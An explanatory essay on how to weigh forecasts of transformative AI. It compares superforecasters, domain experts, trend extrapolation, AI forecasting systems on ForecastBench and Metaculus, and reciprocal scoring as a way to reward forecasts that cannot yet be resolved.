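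People also disagree about how to judge whether a forecast of transformative AI has come true. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that forecasting platforms are well calibrated on precise, short-term questions, but that nobody knows whether this holds for vague, distant ones.

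Finally, every wave of infection peaks, because people become immune or change their behaviour. AI progress may slow as well, for lack of chips, electricity or money, but forecasters have no past waves from which to estimate when. The pandemic is therefore a better guide to forecasts of next year's AI than to forecasts of 2040.

### The case for general track records

There is strong reason to trust forecasters with good general records, because forecasts based on base rates are usually more accurate. Most predictions of dramatic change are wrong or early, and AI has fallen short of expectations several times since the 1950s.

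A recent study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms supports this caution. Events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted (EconoTimes (2026), *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*). The Israeli science site Hayadan reports that the crowds gave too much probability to events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too little in elections (Blizovsky (2026), *Study from Tel Aviv University*). Someone who routinely discounted exciting claims about technology would have beaten the crowds on average.

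Transformative AI also depends on more than AI research. Governments may restrict it, companies may be slow to use it, and some of the feared catastrophes involve a struggle that people might win. Knowing how to train a model helps little in predicting these outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the 2022 tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of a biological catastrophe, while accepting that they may be wrong.

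The weak point is how forecasters update from the base rate. Suppose that two of 20 technologies that people expected to transform the economy within 20 years did so. The base rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A forecaster who thinks AI's recent progress is three times as likely if a transformation is coming as if it isn't gets odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. One who thinks it is 20 times as likely gets 20 to 9, or 69%. They disagree only about the evidence on AI, the area where superforecasters have done worst. The study of a million questions can't settle this, because crowds could overestimate technology on average and still underestimate AI.

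A group's forecast can also depend on how it combines its members' estimates. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, drops the most extreme estimates and takes the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. If the remaining estimates are 1%, 10% and 50%, this method gives about 9%, while a simple average gives 20%. Researchers can check which method works better on questions that resolve soon, but for distant questions they have to assume that one does.

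### The case for records earned on AI

The alternative is to trust people who have already forecast AI well. Specialist knowledge should matter more for AI than for geopolitics, because most people who follow the news have a fair idea of how elections and wars go, but few know how companies train AI models. Nobody can look up how often similar technologies have succeeded, either. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual AI outcomes two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. The COVID-19 models also support relying on a record in AI itself, since recent accuracy on the same quantity was a better guide to later accuracy than accuracy on a related one.

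This is a reason to judge forecasters by their track records rather than their credentials. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, warns that its respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting. Their answers also changed substantially with the wording of the questions. The paper cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking, and were much lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. The average of many noisy answers can still be accurate, but not if the wording pushes them all in one direction.

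Track records on AI can also make people who expect fast progress look more accurate than they are. Suppose there are 100 questions of the form "will this happen by 2035?", each with a 30% chance, and ten of the events have happened by 2026. Only those ten questions have answers, because the others can't resolve as "no" before 2035. On those ten, a forecaster who always said 30% has a Brier score of 0.49, and one who always said 90% has 0.01. Once all 100 questions close, the forecaster who said 30% should average 0.21 and the one who said 90% should average 0.57.

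*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the problem with 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. The data, collected in August 2024, included 35 events whose outcomes were known although their scheduled dates were still in the future. Including these events visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasters appeared. The 2022 tournament's Mathematical Olympiad question is open to this bias because participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold. The tournament's questions about benchmark scores are less exposed.

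### The case for extending measured trends

Others would rely less on people and more on measurements, since a simple trend rule held its own against the participants in the 2022 tournament. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the participants' forecasts with the figures that Epoch AI put into a model of when transformative AI might arrive. One of the inputs is the yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs:

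| Source | Yearly growth | Implied growth over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 1.5 to 2.1 times |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 1.5 to 3.5 times |
| Epoch AI | 34% to 91.4% | 8 to 94 times |

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run in 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that a company had spent $60 million on one in 2023. The experts got the starting point right but expected growth far below Epoch AI's range.

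The ends of Epoch AI's range are a factor of 12 apart after seven years, which also shows the method's main weakness. People who agree to extend a trend may still disagree about which one, especially soon after the pace changes. Todd split the difference between the old trend and the new one, and thinks he gave too little weight to a further speed-up. Trends can also end, which is why the simple curve for COVID-19 deaths did much worse at four weeks than at one.

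Forecasters also can't learn from a trend in benchmark scores what score AI needs to transform the economy. So far, scores have risen sharply without large effects on output or employment. Extending trends is therefore a better way to forecast AI's capabilities than its effects.

### The case against relying on any short-run record

Accuracy over months may reveal nothing about accuracy over decades. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that forecasters can't practise on long-term questions, because each one takes years to resolve. Some people train on questions about the past whose answers they don't know, but this is an imperfect substitute. Forecasters may also learn habits from short-term questions that hurt them on long-term ones, such as expecting things to change slowly. If a quantity doubles every six months, a forecast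 of no change is about 11% too low after one month and 94% too low after two years.

The 2022 tournament provides the only direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers, then compared the groups' estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

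However, 38 questions are a weak test. Many of them were about unlikely events that didn't happen, on which nearly everyone scores well. Luck in the scores also hides real links, because

expected correlation = true correlation × √(share of the differences in scores that comes from skill)

If the true correlation is 0.3 and a quarter of the differences come from skill, the tournament should show a correlation of about 0.15. With 169 participants, luck alone often produces correlations nearly that large, so the tournament could easily have missed a moderate link.

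Even with more questions, the test would still compare forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, because the outcomes are not yet known. A strong correlation would have shown that good short-run forecasters share a view of the long run, but not that the view is correct. A correlation near zero also does not show that their long-run judgement is poor.

Tetlock's earlier study counts somewhat against the extreme version of this position, because experts' short-range and long-range calibration were correlated. But "long-range" there meant about five years, and the tournament's next questions, which resolve in 2030, will test a similar period. The superforecasters gave Bostrom's affirmation of AGI a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he affirms it, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor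 of only about 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute compares their forecasts with people's on ForecastBench, a set of yes/no questions. Half of the scored questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and interest rates, and the other half come from public forecasting platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also scored better than the superforecasters' median on the questions from forecasting platforms, which no AI had done before.

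Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, and the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare them with systems answering different questions two years later. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, only about eight superforecasters answered each question, and they did not work in teams. The institute says the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

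Some AI systems may also copy human forecasts. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 prediction market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. A copied price can score well but adds no information. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest rate decisions.

Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions. Wilson reports that the ten best AI systems trailed ten professionals by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the professionals beat every individual AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks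 AI systems are close to competing with the best people, which he had doubted a year earlier, although he works with a company that makes such systems. AI systems therefore seem to be roughly as good as professionals at forecasting ordinary, short questions.

It is unclear how far this extends. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that language models' accuracy depended heavily on a question's topic and wording. Giving them recent news helped on some topics and hurt on others, where they overweighted rumours and recent events or drifted from the question's definitions. Such drift would be a serious mistake on a question about AGI, because the answer depends so much on the definition.

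Policymakers need conditional forecasts to make decisions about AI, such as the chance of a catastrophe if governments license large training runs. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

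Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether a policy would help. Governments might introduce licences only after a frightening accident, so a catastrophe could be more likely in worlds with licences even if the licences reduce the danger. One solution is to forecast every combination of relevant conditions. Ten yes/no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but not for an AI system. To test whether this works, the institute's researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

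Like human forecasters, AI systems have tended to underestimate AI progress. PulseAugur's *More capable LLMs make worse forecasts on specific risk-heavy tasks* summarises tests in which more capable language models gave worse forecast ranges than weaker ones when growth was accelerating or conditions could suddenly change, including in simulated epidemics. One of the models was Llama 3.1, which is well behind current systems, so newer ones may do better.

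The institute nevertheless began publishing AI forecasts of catastrophe in September 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Its dashboard takes the median of four leading models. They gave these chances of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, and experts on the institute's panel had answered a similar question that spring:

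| By the end of | AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months. The institute chose the models for their general ability, not their forecasting records. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so they may share errors. The forecasts for 2030 will also be almost impossible to compare, because if no catastrophe occurs, the outcome will favour the experts by a factor of less than 1.002 (0.997 ÷ 0.9953).

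### Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

Researchers have looked for ways to reward careful forecasts of events that are too distant or too rare to score. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into two separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. People who expect the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because the best way to predict a careful team's forecast is to work out the right answer.

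Everyone could also score well by agreeing on a lazy answer, such as zero deaths from future pandemics. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster known to work hard is enough to prevent this, since the others must then match that person's answer. They also recommend large teams, so that one team rarely has useful information that the other lacks. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

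To test the method, they randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups in June 2021. Everyone forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew its forecasts wouldn't be scored. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a measure that used people's full forecast ranges, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. But the superforecasters were the most accurate group on the main measure, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the panel is wrong.

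In the summer of 2020, the researchers also used reciprocal scoring on a question that nobody could resolve. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated the effects of 11 policies and two combinations of them by predicting American COVID-19 deaths with and without each. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both expected the largest effect from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, and the pooled forecast was that this would save over 40,000 lives that year. Later studies supported some of the rankings, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

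As a group, the same forecasters greatly underestimated the overall death toll. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the later official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. When two teams read the same research and news, their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from correcting a shared error. In the researchers' model, a forecaster's best answer is

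answer = (a × own estimate + b × expected forecast of the others) ÷ (a + b)

where a is how much the forecaster cares about being right and b is the size of the prize for matching the others. If everyone's information is unbiased, the two estimates are the same and people answer honestly. But suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance and expects the others to say 2%. With a equal to b, the best answer is 6%, and with a prize three times as important, it is 4%. After the pandemic tournament, seven of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the differences were small.

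This matters for AI because the forecasters who expected the fastest progress were often both in the minority and closest to the truth. Organisers could put superforecasters on one team and AI specialists on the other, so that each had to work out why the other disagreed. But the prize would still go to whoever best guessed the other team's opinion, even if that opinion was wrong.
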